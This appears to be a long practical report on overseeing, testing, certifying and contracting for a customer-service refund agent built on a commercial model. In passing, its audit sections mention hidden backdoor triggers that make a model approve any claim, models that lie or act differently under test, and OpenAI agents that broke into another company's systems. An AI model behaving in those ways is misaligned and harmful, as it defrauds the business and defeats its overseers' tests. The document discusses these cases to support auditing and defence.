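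Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was correct, the radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. Refund reviewers answer easier questions but have much less training.

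The problem is worse when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is a good argument against having people approve every refund when only 1% are wrong. In the earlier example, 41% of the 1,000 doubtful cases are wrong, so the reviewer has a reason to stay alert.

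Missed errors raise the threshold. If a reviewer never spoils a correct decision but misses half of the agent's errors, review saves only €60 per error, and the threshold is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If the reviewer misses 90% of the errors, the threshold is 50%, so review is worth paying for only when the agent is wrong at least half of the time.

### From approving each step to interrupting

Anthropic's 2026 study is more favourable to people who stop approving every action. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to watching for trouble.

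That reading is plausible, but interruptions don't measure how many errors people catch. Corrections and missing technical context accounted for 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which gives them more to correct. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect a preference they had from the start.

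The strategy also suits programmers better than refund staff, because a programmer knows the project, watches one agent and will soon run the code. A refund reviewer handles cases from dozens of unrelated customers and may never learn whether a decision was right. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones, which suggests that people supervise less as tasks get harder.

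Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. For the travel company, this supports an hourly limit on payments, a working off switch, and human approval for the few refunds risky enough to justify it.

### The moral crumple zone

A weak review can be worse for the reviewer than no review. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the automation had made it hard for the operators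 to understand what was happening.

If an employee had approved the €120 refund to the Lisbon customer, the trace would have recorded a human approval and the employee's name. The employee would have had 39 other cases that day and seen a screen with the amount, the cancelled flight and a row of passed checks. The screen would not have shown the expired policy that the agent used, and the employee could not have repaired the document search. The consultancy and the travel company's managers could still have said that a person had checked the payment.

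An operator's negligence and a company's design can both contribute to an accident. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly and that Uber did too little to keep its drivers attentive during long, monotonous trips. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

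Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. A client can still use her idea to test its own procedure. If a reviewer had no realistic chance of catching an error, the company should not count the approval as a safeguard or hold it against the reviewer. This matters more where a model provider's terms require human review, since a signature alone may satisfy the wording.

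### How to make review work

Reviewers need enough time to read each case, and the company can check whether they have it by timing their reviews. If the average case takes ten minutes and somebody approves 30 in half an hour, they are not reading them. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each case may be searching for facts that the screen should provide.

They also need the authority to refuse a payment, change its amount and stop the agent for a whole category of cases, without asking a manager each time. Measuring staff only by the number of cases they close will discourage them from using this authority, since approving is faster than refusing.

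The screen should show the evidence before the agent's conclusion. For the Lisbon customer, that means the price of each flight, which one the airline cancelled, and the current policy from a source other than the agent's own search. The reviewer then enters an amount before seeing the agent's €120. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so the staff may ask for the old screen back. An explanation written by the agent may do harm, because fluent writing can make a wrong refund look well considered.

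A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the cases they review. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The travel company could add 20 invented cases with a wrong refund to the 1,200 that its staff review each month, which would take little more than three hours. If the reviewers catch 36 of the 60 errors planted over three months, their detection rate is 60%, give or take 12 percentage points. The company can use this figure in the threshold formula instead of a guess.

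The planted cases should copy real mistakes, such as a refund calculated under an expired policy, because reviewers would catch an obvious error, such as a €24,000 refund on a €240 ticket, without checking carefully. The scaffold must prevent any money from moving if a reviewer approves a planted case. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which cases contain them. If most reviewers miss the same error, the company should check the review screen for problems before it examines the reviewers' performance.

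### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Even a good review process needs people, and some companies have cut their service staff because they expected AI to need less help than it did. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. It froze hiring in 2023 and introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that AI was soon handling two thirds of its service conversations.

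CX Dive reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in 2025 that cost had been too dominant a concern and had led to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting service staff again and promised that customers could always reach a person. According to McKay's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, the new staff would work remotely on an "Uber-type" model and eventually replace Klarna's outsourced agents.

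Klarna has kept its automation and rebuilt the escalation path, which many accounts wrongly present as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the AI agent did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). He expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, Fortune (2026) reported. In 2026, Klarna was still using AI for routine questions and people for more complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

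Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work its AI would remove. In July 2025 it announced that a voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders had to answer the phone. The bank reversed the decision after the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the bank apologised to the staff and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

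The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls was already hard to reconcile with 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, those calls take about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time weeks. Each call would have to take about 51 minutes to fill 45 jobs. The employees may have had other duties, but then a fall in calls would be even weaker evidence that the bank no longer needed them.

The bank has since gone much further, despite its 2025 mistake. Its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee by May 2026, and hundreds of outsourced chat workers in South Africa have reportedly lost their jobs, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. But the chatbot's figure doesn't measure how many answers were correct, and it can include customers who gave up. A client should compare this figure with repeat contacts and complaints before it reduces its staff.

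Evidence on how often companies regret cutting roles because of AI is weak. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it, IBTimes UK reported. Of those, 38% cited a greater need for human oversight or quality control than they had expected. A large company counts even if it rehired only one person, and Robert Half makes money by finding staff for employers. The reasons managers gave are still useful, because oversight and quality control are the work that an escalation path requires.

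### Laws on reaching a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 requires the companies it covers to provide a person when a customer asks for one, and bans fully automated customer service (Tirant, 2025). Companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026). The threshold formula doesn't apply to these requests, because the company must provide a person even if the agent is almost certainly correct.

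The law published in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), covers passenger transport companies of any size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. A travel company that sells tickets but operates no flights would need to check whether it meets any of these thresholds. The law applies wherever a company is based, even if another firm, such as a consultancy, runs its customer service. Monlex (2026), a law firm that advises hotel chains, recommends that bots let customers switch to a person at any point, including the start.

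A European Union directive gives a narrower right, limited to financial contracts made at a distance. Consumers can ask for human intervention when a company uses a chatbot or automated advice, according to the European Parliament. The right applies before the customer signs the contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The rules took effect on June 19, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023), and Ireland has put them into its own law (Mason Hayes & Curran, 2026). They could affect the travel company if it also sells travel insurance, but they do not cover its refunds.

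The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention after certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Whether refusing a €240 refund qualifies is debatable. As of June 2025, EU consumers had no cross-industry right to insist on dealing with a person, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

A right to reach a person also affects how many staff a company needs. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) describes the Spanish standard for phone calls as an average wait of less than three minutes, whereas Monlex advises its clients to measure whether they answer 95% of calls within three minutes. If calls take ten minutes and arrive at random, one employee working alone can keep the average wait under three minutes only if they are busy less than about 23% of the time. Five employees sharing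 the calls can be busy 70% of the time. To answer 95% of calls within three minutes, the same five could be busy slightly less than half of the time.

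## What a client can check without access to the model

An employee who reviews refunds judges one case at a time. The travel company also has to decide, without seeing inside the model, whether the agent as a whole is good enough to serve customers.

A client first needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "the agent gets fewer than 1% of refund decisions wrong" rather than "the agent is reliable." *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as an assessment of evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope. The claim determines what kind of access the test requires.

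### Four forms of access

| Access to | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often the agent decides correctly on the cases tried | The cause of a failure, and failures on inputs that nobody tried |
| Traces | Which document, tool result or check led to a wrong refund | Anything the scaffold didn't record, and faults that no case has triggered yet |
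| Instructions and code | Whether a limit exists and applies to every refund | How the model will respond to the instructions |
| Model internals | Hidden behaviour, and unusual inputs that make the model fail | Whether refunds follow the company's policy, and faults in the scaffold |

Additional access can mean reading the code around the model rather than examining the model itself. Suppose the company asks the agent for an excessive refund 1,000 times and gets 1,000 refusals. It still can't tell whether the refusals came from the model or the code, and if they came from the model, the next attempt might succeed. A programmer who reads the few lines that compare the refund with the price paid can tell whether the code will block every future excessive refund.

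*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside users often observe behaviour that doesn't occur in a developer's controlled tests. The travel company's live cases therefore give it evidence that even the model provider doesn't have.

### The case against black-box audits

Auditors have "black-box" access when they can only put questions to a system and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this kind of access has several built-in weaknesses. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They will probably miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. And a developer who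 knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

With "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal calculations, auditors can use software to search for failures directly, by working out which changes to an input make a failure more likely. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' political views. Without this access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal state would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

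The researchers also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. A client may be able to negotiate with the agent's builder for the scaffold's code and instructions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a paper from later in 2024, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It mainly argues that querying a system produces concrete evidence about that system, and that the results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because the provider's servers can change the next day, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. But a query tests the model together with the client's own instructions and tools, which an audit of the weights alone leaves out.

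The most useful answer so far comes from an experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. The value of access depended on the question the auditor had to answer.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large auditors, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect a developer who secretly reports the model's answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made.

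The third task was to detect lies by language models, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 of auditors with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditors had not trained on.

A refund error rate is an average over outputs, like the gap between two groups, so the travel company should probably put its effort into more test cases. But the comparison is loose, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs each.

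### Judging the agent like a contractor

Another objection to Casper and colleagues draws on everyday hiring. A company that hires an accountant asks for references, starts with a trial period, reviews some of the work and limits what the accountant can sign, all without examining the accountant's brain. On this view, a client needs good evidence about outcomes and can leave the model's internals to the provider.

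A company can probably measure the refund agent's ordinary mistakes without access to the model, by counting how often the agent pays the wrong amount. It can also test for some kinds of unfairness. For example, staff could submit 200 hardship claims twice, once in fluent English and once in broken English. If the agent approves 80% of the fluent versions and 65% of the others, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

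Random tests are unlikely to find a hidden trigger. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains wording that makes the model approve any claim. A test with 3,000 random cases has only a 3% chance of including such a message, but a fraudster who discovers the wording can use it every day. Casper and colleagues are right that outside tests are too weak in this case. The policy check in the refund tool still limits what the fraudster can gain, but it doesn't cover hardship claims, so a person should review those.

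An agent also needs more testing than a contractor would. The provider can replace or alter the model from one month to the next. An error in how the agent interprets its instructions affects all 10,000 cases, not just those one employee handles. References are also less useful, because the consultancy's other clients use different instructions and tools.

### An acceptance test without specialists

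Clients use an acceptance test to check whether the finished agent does what they ordered. The travel company's refund staff can design one without knowing how the model works.

The client first writes down what counts as a failure, such as a wrong amount, a payment to the wrong person or the refusal of a valid claim. The client also has to decide how to count cases that the agent hands over to a person. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and escalates. But an agent that escalated everything would then never fail, so the client should also limit how many cases the agent can escalate, say to 15%.

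The staff then draw 600 cases at random from the past year's records, because choosing memorable cases would give too many disputes and too few routine refunds. They work out the correct result for each case under the current policy, since the original decision may have followed an old rule or been wrong. At ten minutes per case, this takes 100 hours.

The company gives 300 of these cases to the consultancy and keeps the other 300 sealed. Suppose the agent gets 21 of the consultancy's cases wrong, and the consultancy adds a line to the agent's instructions to fix each one. The agent now scores 100% on those 300 cases. If the new lines fit only the 21 cases they were written for, the agent will still get about 21 of the sealed cases wrong.

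After sealed cases run through the consultancy's scaffold, its engineers may be able to read them in the traces. If the agent fails and the consultancy repairs it, the next test therefore needs new cases. The company should prepare a second sealed set, which takes another 50 hours.

The client should run each case several times and in different wordings, as in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, to see whether the agent is consistent. But running 60 cases five times is no substitute for running 300 different cases. If none of the 60 involves a customer with two overlapping bookings, repeating them won't show how the agent handles such a customer.

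After launch, the company can make test purchases. An employee creates a booking under an invented name, pays with a company card, marks the flight as cancelled and asks the agent for a refund. This tests the live system from the chat window to the arrival of the money, including parts that the acceptance test replaced with dummies. Twenty purchases a month would have an 88% chance of encountering a fault that affects 10% of cases. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is only 18%, so test purchases can't replace sampling real cases.

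### The rule of three

Suppose the agent handles all 300 sealed cases correctly. This doesn't prove that it never fails, but it does limit how often it is likely to fail. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company wants to find the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

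(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A client that checks 300 cases and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get that limit down to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. Statisticians call this method of estimation the rule of three.

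If some cases fail, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number.

| Failures found | Number that replaces the 3 | Upper limit after 300 cases | Upper limit after 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails in only 0.2% of cases has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. If the company uses 775 cases and allows up to three failures, it can still conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, and the same agent has about a 93% chance of passing.

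Preparing 3,000 cases by hand would take 500 hours. The staff decide every live case anyway during the two-week parallel run, which provides about 4,700 decisions for comparison with much less extra work.

Casper and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee anything about a black-box system from a finite number of queries "without additional assumptions". The rule of three depends on several such assumptions, and the company should check each one.

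- **The test cases must resemble the live ones.** A sample from spring says little about a week of winter storms. The limit also applies only to the average. About 30 of the 300 cases concern partly used tickets, so a clean result limits the failure rate for those tickets only to about 10%.
- **Nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure.** Customers who attack the agent don't send random messages.
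- **The staff must recognise every failure.** If they miss one in five, the real limit after 300 apparently clean cases is 1.25%.
- **The agent must stay the same.** A new model version voids the result, and so can a new instruction, tool or policy document.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, as the Claude bugs of August 2025 showed, so the company still needs its regression tests and live monitoring after a clean result.

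### Certificates, system cards and the AI Agent Index

The consultancy may offer certificates as evidence that its agent is trustworthy. The table compares the most common kinds of outside assurance and two sources of public information about models and agents. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents so that insurers will cover them.

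| Source | What someone examines | Examiner | Who pays | Does it cover the refund agent as configured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a service firm's security controls worked over a stated period | Independent accounting firm | The firm under audit | It may cover systems the agent runs on, but not refund decisions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation manages its AI risks through a documented system | Accredited certification body | The organisation | No |
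| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls, and its behaviour in simulated attacks and failures | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | The vendor that wants the certificate | Only if this agent is the one certified |
| System card | A model's abilities and risks | The provider, sometimes with outside testers | The provider | No |
| AI Agent Index | Public information on 30 agents | Mostly university researchers | Academic project | No |

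A SOC 2 report can show whether the consultancy controlled who could read customers' data, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that it has a procedure for assessing AI risks. Neither shows whether the agent applies the right policy, so the consultancy could hold both even if its agent paid the Lisbon customer €120 under an expired one.

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to what a client needs. Schellman (2026), the standard's first accredited auditor, explains that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, an auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, which few clients could do themselves. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the American accountants' body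 behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a certification for AI systems and agents.

The arrangement has weak points. AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, and the vendor chooses both the auditor and the agent to certify. AIUC also profits from the certificates it issues.

A vendor's certificate may cover a platform rather than the agents that clients build on it. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes how ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, earned its certificate after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Insurers can now cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The platform runs over three million agents, so the tests can't have covered every agent's instructions. The rule of three doesn't apply to these results either, because simulated attacks are not a random sample of a client's cases. The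 travel company should ask which agent the auditors tested, when they tested it, which model and instructions it used, and what failed.

Public information about AI agents has large gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers disclosed about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. There was no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety and evaluation. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card; other system cards describe the underlying model. About two thirds of the safety entries for business platforms were blank, although security certificates such as SOC 2 were common among the developers.

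An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests, and only four of the 30 companies gave the researchers substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for one purpose, so it wouldn't cover the refund agent. Its account of HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, still describes the travel company's position well. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform, and the business that deploys an agent can't inspect the model. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its system but published neither the method nor the results.

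### The auditors due by December 31

Model providers are about to get more outside scrutiny. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027.

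Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

The results will probably be of little use to the travel company, because the accord concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An auditor could find the controls for all of these in order while the refund agent kept paying wrong amounts. But a client might learn from the results whether the provider would notice a model using its tools in unauthorised ways, which matters for an agent with a login to the payment system.

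Evaluators already at work have different degrees of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six employees of the nonprofit METR have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data or the model's architecture. Without customer data, METR can't check how Claude handles a particular client's refunds.

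Outside investigations can be narrow. In an earlier one, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

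Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that come closer to meeting a client's needs. These would also cover harm from unreliable performance, and each would state how much confidence its conclusions deserve on a four-level scale. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A client would also still have to test its own configuration.

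### When the provider is also the builder

Independence is already a problem in audits of the providers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for such work, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government money should fund evaluators in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the AI companies.

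Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents this as an advantage because the firm knows how companies use models in practice. It does have that knowledge, but a firm that earns money by installing a provider's models also has a reason to evaluate them leniently.

The conflict is greater for a client whose agent is built by the provider's own engineers, such as those of the OpenAI Deployment Company. The same group may choose the test cases, grade them with its own model, store the traces and report the score. The result can be too favourable even if the engineers are honest. If the agent fails 6 of 300 cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3.9%. If the builder then persuades the client that five of those cases were ambiguous and shouldn't count as failures, the limit falls to 1.6% even though the agent hasn't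 improved.

The travel company can prevent this by having its refund staff settle ambiguous cases before the agent receives them. It should also keep the sealed cases itself, and any model it uses as a judge should come from another company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that companies be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor. A client can apply the same idea by hiring a tester that sells no agents built on the provider's models. The tester needs only the sealed cases, some test bookings and the chat window that any customer can use.

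## How contracts divide the risk

Tests and reviews make wrong refunds rarer, but some will still reach customers. The travel company pays for these first because it sold the ticket. Its contracts with the consultancy and the model provider determine how much it can recover from them, and usually leave it with most of the loss.

### Who has a contract with whom

The end customer has a contract only with the travel company. If the agent pays €120 instead of €150, the customer claims the missing €30 from the travel company, whatever caused the error.

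The travel company can then turn to the consultancy. Their contract states what the consultancy had to deliver, how long it must repair defects for free and how much it owes if its work causes a loss. If the scaffold lacked a check that the consultancy had promised, the travel company has a claim. If the model failed, the consultancy will probably cite a clause that excludes other companies' services.

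The right to claim from the provider depends on who opened the account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* defines the "Customer" as the organisation that accepts the terms, and "Users" as that organisation's own customers and end users. If the consultancy opened the account, the travel company is one of the consultancy's users and has no contract with Anthropic. It can claim from the consultancy, which may or may not then claim from Anthropic.

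Duties pass down this chain more easily than rights. Anthropic holds its customer responsible when the customer's users break the usage rules, so a careful consultancy copies those rules into its contracts. The consultancy has no similar reason to pass on the few promises that Anthropic makes.

The travel company can't always fix this by taking over the account later. Anthropic's customers need its written consent to transfer their rights, and OpenAI banned the sale or transfer of API keys in its services agreement of May 2025. The travel company can more easily open the account itself before the build starts and give the consultancy access.

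### Anthropic's terms, clause by clause

These are the standard terms as of November 2026. A large customer may negotiate better ones, but a company that spends $60,000 a year on model calls probably can't.

Clause D.3 requires the customer to judge whether the model's outputs suit the customer's purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users that factual statements in the outputs may be false and need independent checking. That warning fits badly with a refund agent, because people ask the agent to find out what the company owes them.

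Under clause L.2, Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and gives no warranty that outputs are accurate or that the service will run without interruption. A wrong refund amount is therefore not in itself a breach of contract, and neither were the 12 hours of downtime in the 90 days to August 26.

Clause L.3 limits what either party owes the other if it breaks the contract. It excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and caps all other losses at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. These limits also apply to negligence, even if the damage was foreseeable. Because the cap depends on fees already paid, it is lowest just after launch, when nobody knows how the agent will behave with real customers. A client paying $5,000 a month whose agent fails after two months could recover at most $10,000.

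An indemnity is a promise to defend another party against an outsider's claim and pay any resulting judgment. In clause K.1, Anthropic gives one only for intellectual property claims. Anthropic would normally have to defend the travel company if a publisher sued because the agent had copied a page from a Lisbon guidebook, but not if 800 underpaid customers sued. Clause K.3 also excludes intellectual property claims that arise from combining the outputs with other companies' technology, and every custom agent combines the two.

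In return, the customer indemnifies Anthropic. Under clause K.2, it must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to data that the customer or its users submit, or to uses that break the usage policy. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to either party's indemnity, so if a traveller sued Anthropic over what happened to a refund request, the travel company might have to pay for Anthropic's defence with no upper limit.

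Clause I.3 allows Anthropic to suspend the service without liability for the customer's losses. The grounds include a security risk, a legal ban, a material increase in Anthropic's costs and a breach of the rules by any user. If a consultancy runs twelve clients on one account, a breach by one client's customer could therefore lead Anthropic to suspend the service for all twelve. Anthropic promises only to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is resolved.

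Anthropic can also end the whole contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, less than half the time the consultancy needed to build the agent. The parties must first try to settle any dispute informally for 45 days. It then goes to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for most others. Legal fees could easily use up a claim worth at most $60,000.

### How OpenAI and Amazon compare

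OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divide the risk in much the same way. The OpenAI column in the table is based on the May 2025 agreement, which OpenAI replaced with a version dated January 1, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, the new version also excludes indirect losses and limits claims to 12 months' fees.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | AWS (2026) |
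|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service matches its documentation in all important respects | None |
| Cap on liability | Fees of the past 12 months | Fees of the past 12 months | Fees of the past 12 months for the service at fault |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, liability that the law doesn't allow a party to limit |
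| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Its data; uses that break the rules | Its applications and data; uses that break the agreement | Any use of the service; disputes with its end users |

OpenAI's 2025 agreement was slightly better for the customer in some respects. OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation, and the cap did not protect a grossly negligent party. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would tell the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract. According to ConductAtlas, the January version keeps this right. The right is of limited use to the travel company, because leaving brings no compensation and OpenAI must first recognise that the service has become worse.

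But the same agreement made the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for judging their accuracy. The customer also had to cover third-party claims related to its own applications, which would include a refund agent. AWS goes further and makes customers cover any dispute with their own end users.

Buying Claude through Amazon does not appear to give a client Amazon's backing for the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models on Bedrock, under a version of Anthropic's terms with the same cap. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS (2026) promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims over the output of certain Amazon models and products, but not Claude. ConductAtlas reports that AWS extended this promise to another of its own services in October.

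AWS's longer notice period may also not apply. AWS generally promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer uses, while Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model. But AWS reserves the right to discontinue Claude Platform, another way to buy Claude through Amazon, at any time, with notice "where practicable".

AWS and OpenAI have begun to write terms for agents that handle money. AWS is previewing a service that lets agents make payments. Customers must test and monitor it, add safeguards such as human approval where appropriate, and accept sole responsibility for transactions and disputes. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what OpenAI's own agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for setting suitable limits on those agents. OpenAI's rules don't directly cover an agent that a consultancy builds on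 the API, but like AWS's terms, they place the risk on the user.

### What the usage policy demands

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also restricts what customers may do with its models. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It names eleven high-risk areas, such as medical advice, credit, housing, employment and insurance. When Claude recommends a decision about someone in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it first and have the authority to change it. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic said its 2025 update limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, but the current policy has no such limit.

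Ordinary refunds aren't on the list, so the refund agent doesn't need a human reviewer under this policy. But like every consumer-facing agent, it must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface.

The agent could still enter a high-risk area, for example if the travel company also sells travel insurance and lets the agent decide claims. Anthropic allows the agent to pay a valid claim in full without review, because that decision is wholly favourable to the customer. If the agent offers half or refuses, a qualified person has to review the decision first. A company that counted only its own losses would instead review the full payments and let the agent reduce or refuse claims without review.

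Legal advice is another of the eleven areas. The policy exempts general information, such as an explanation of passenger-rights law, but an agent that tells a particular customer they have no right to compensation for their delay may be advising them on their legal rights. The boundary isn't obvious, so the consultancy should ask Anthropic about it or send such questions to staff.

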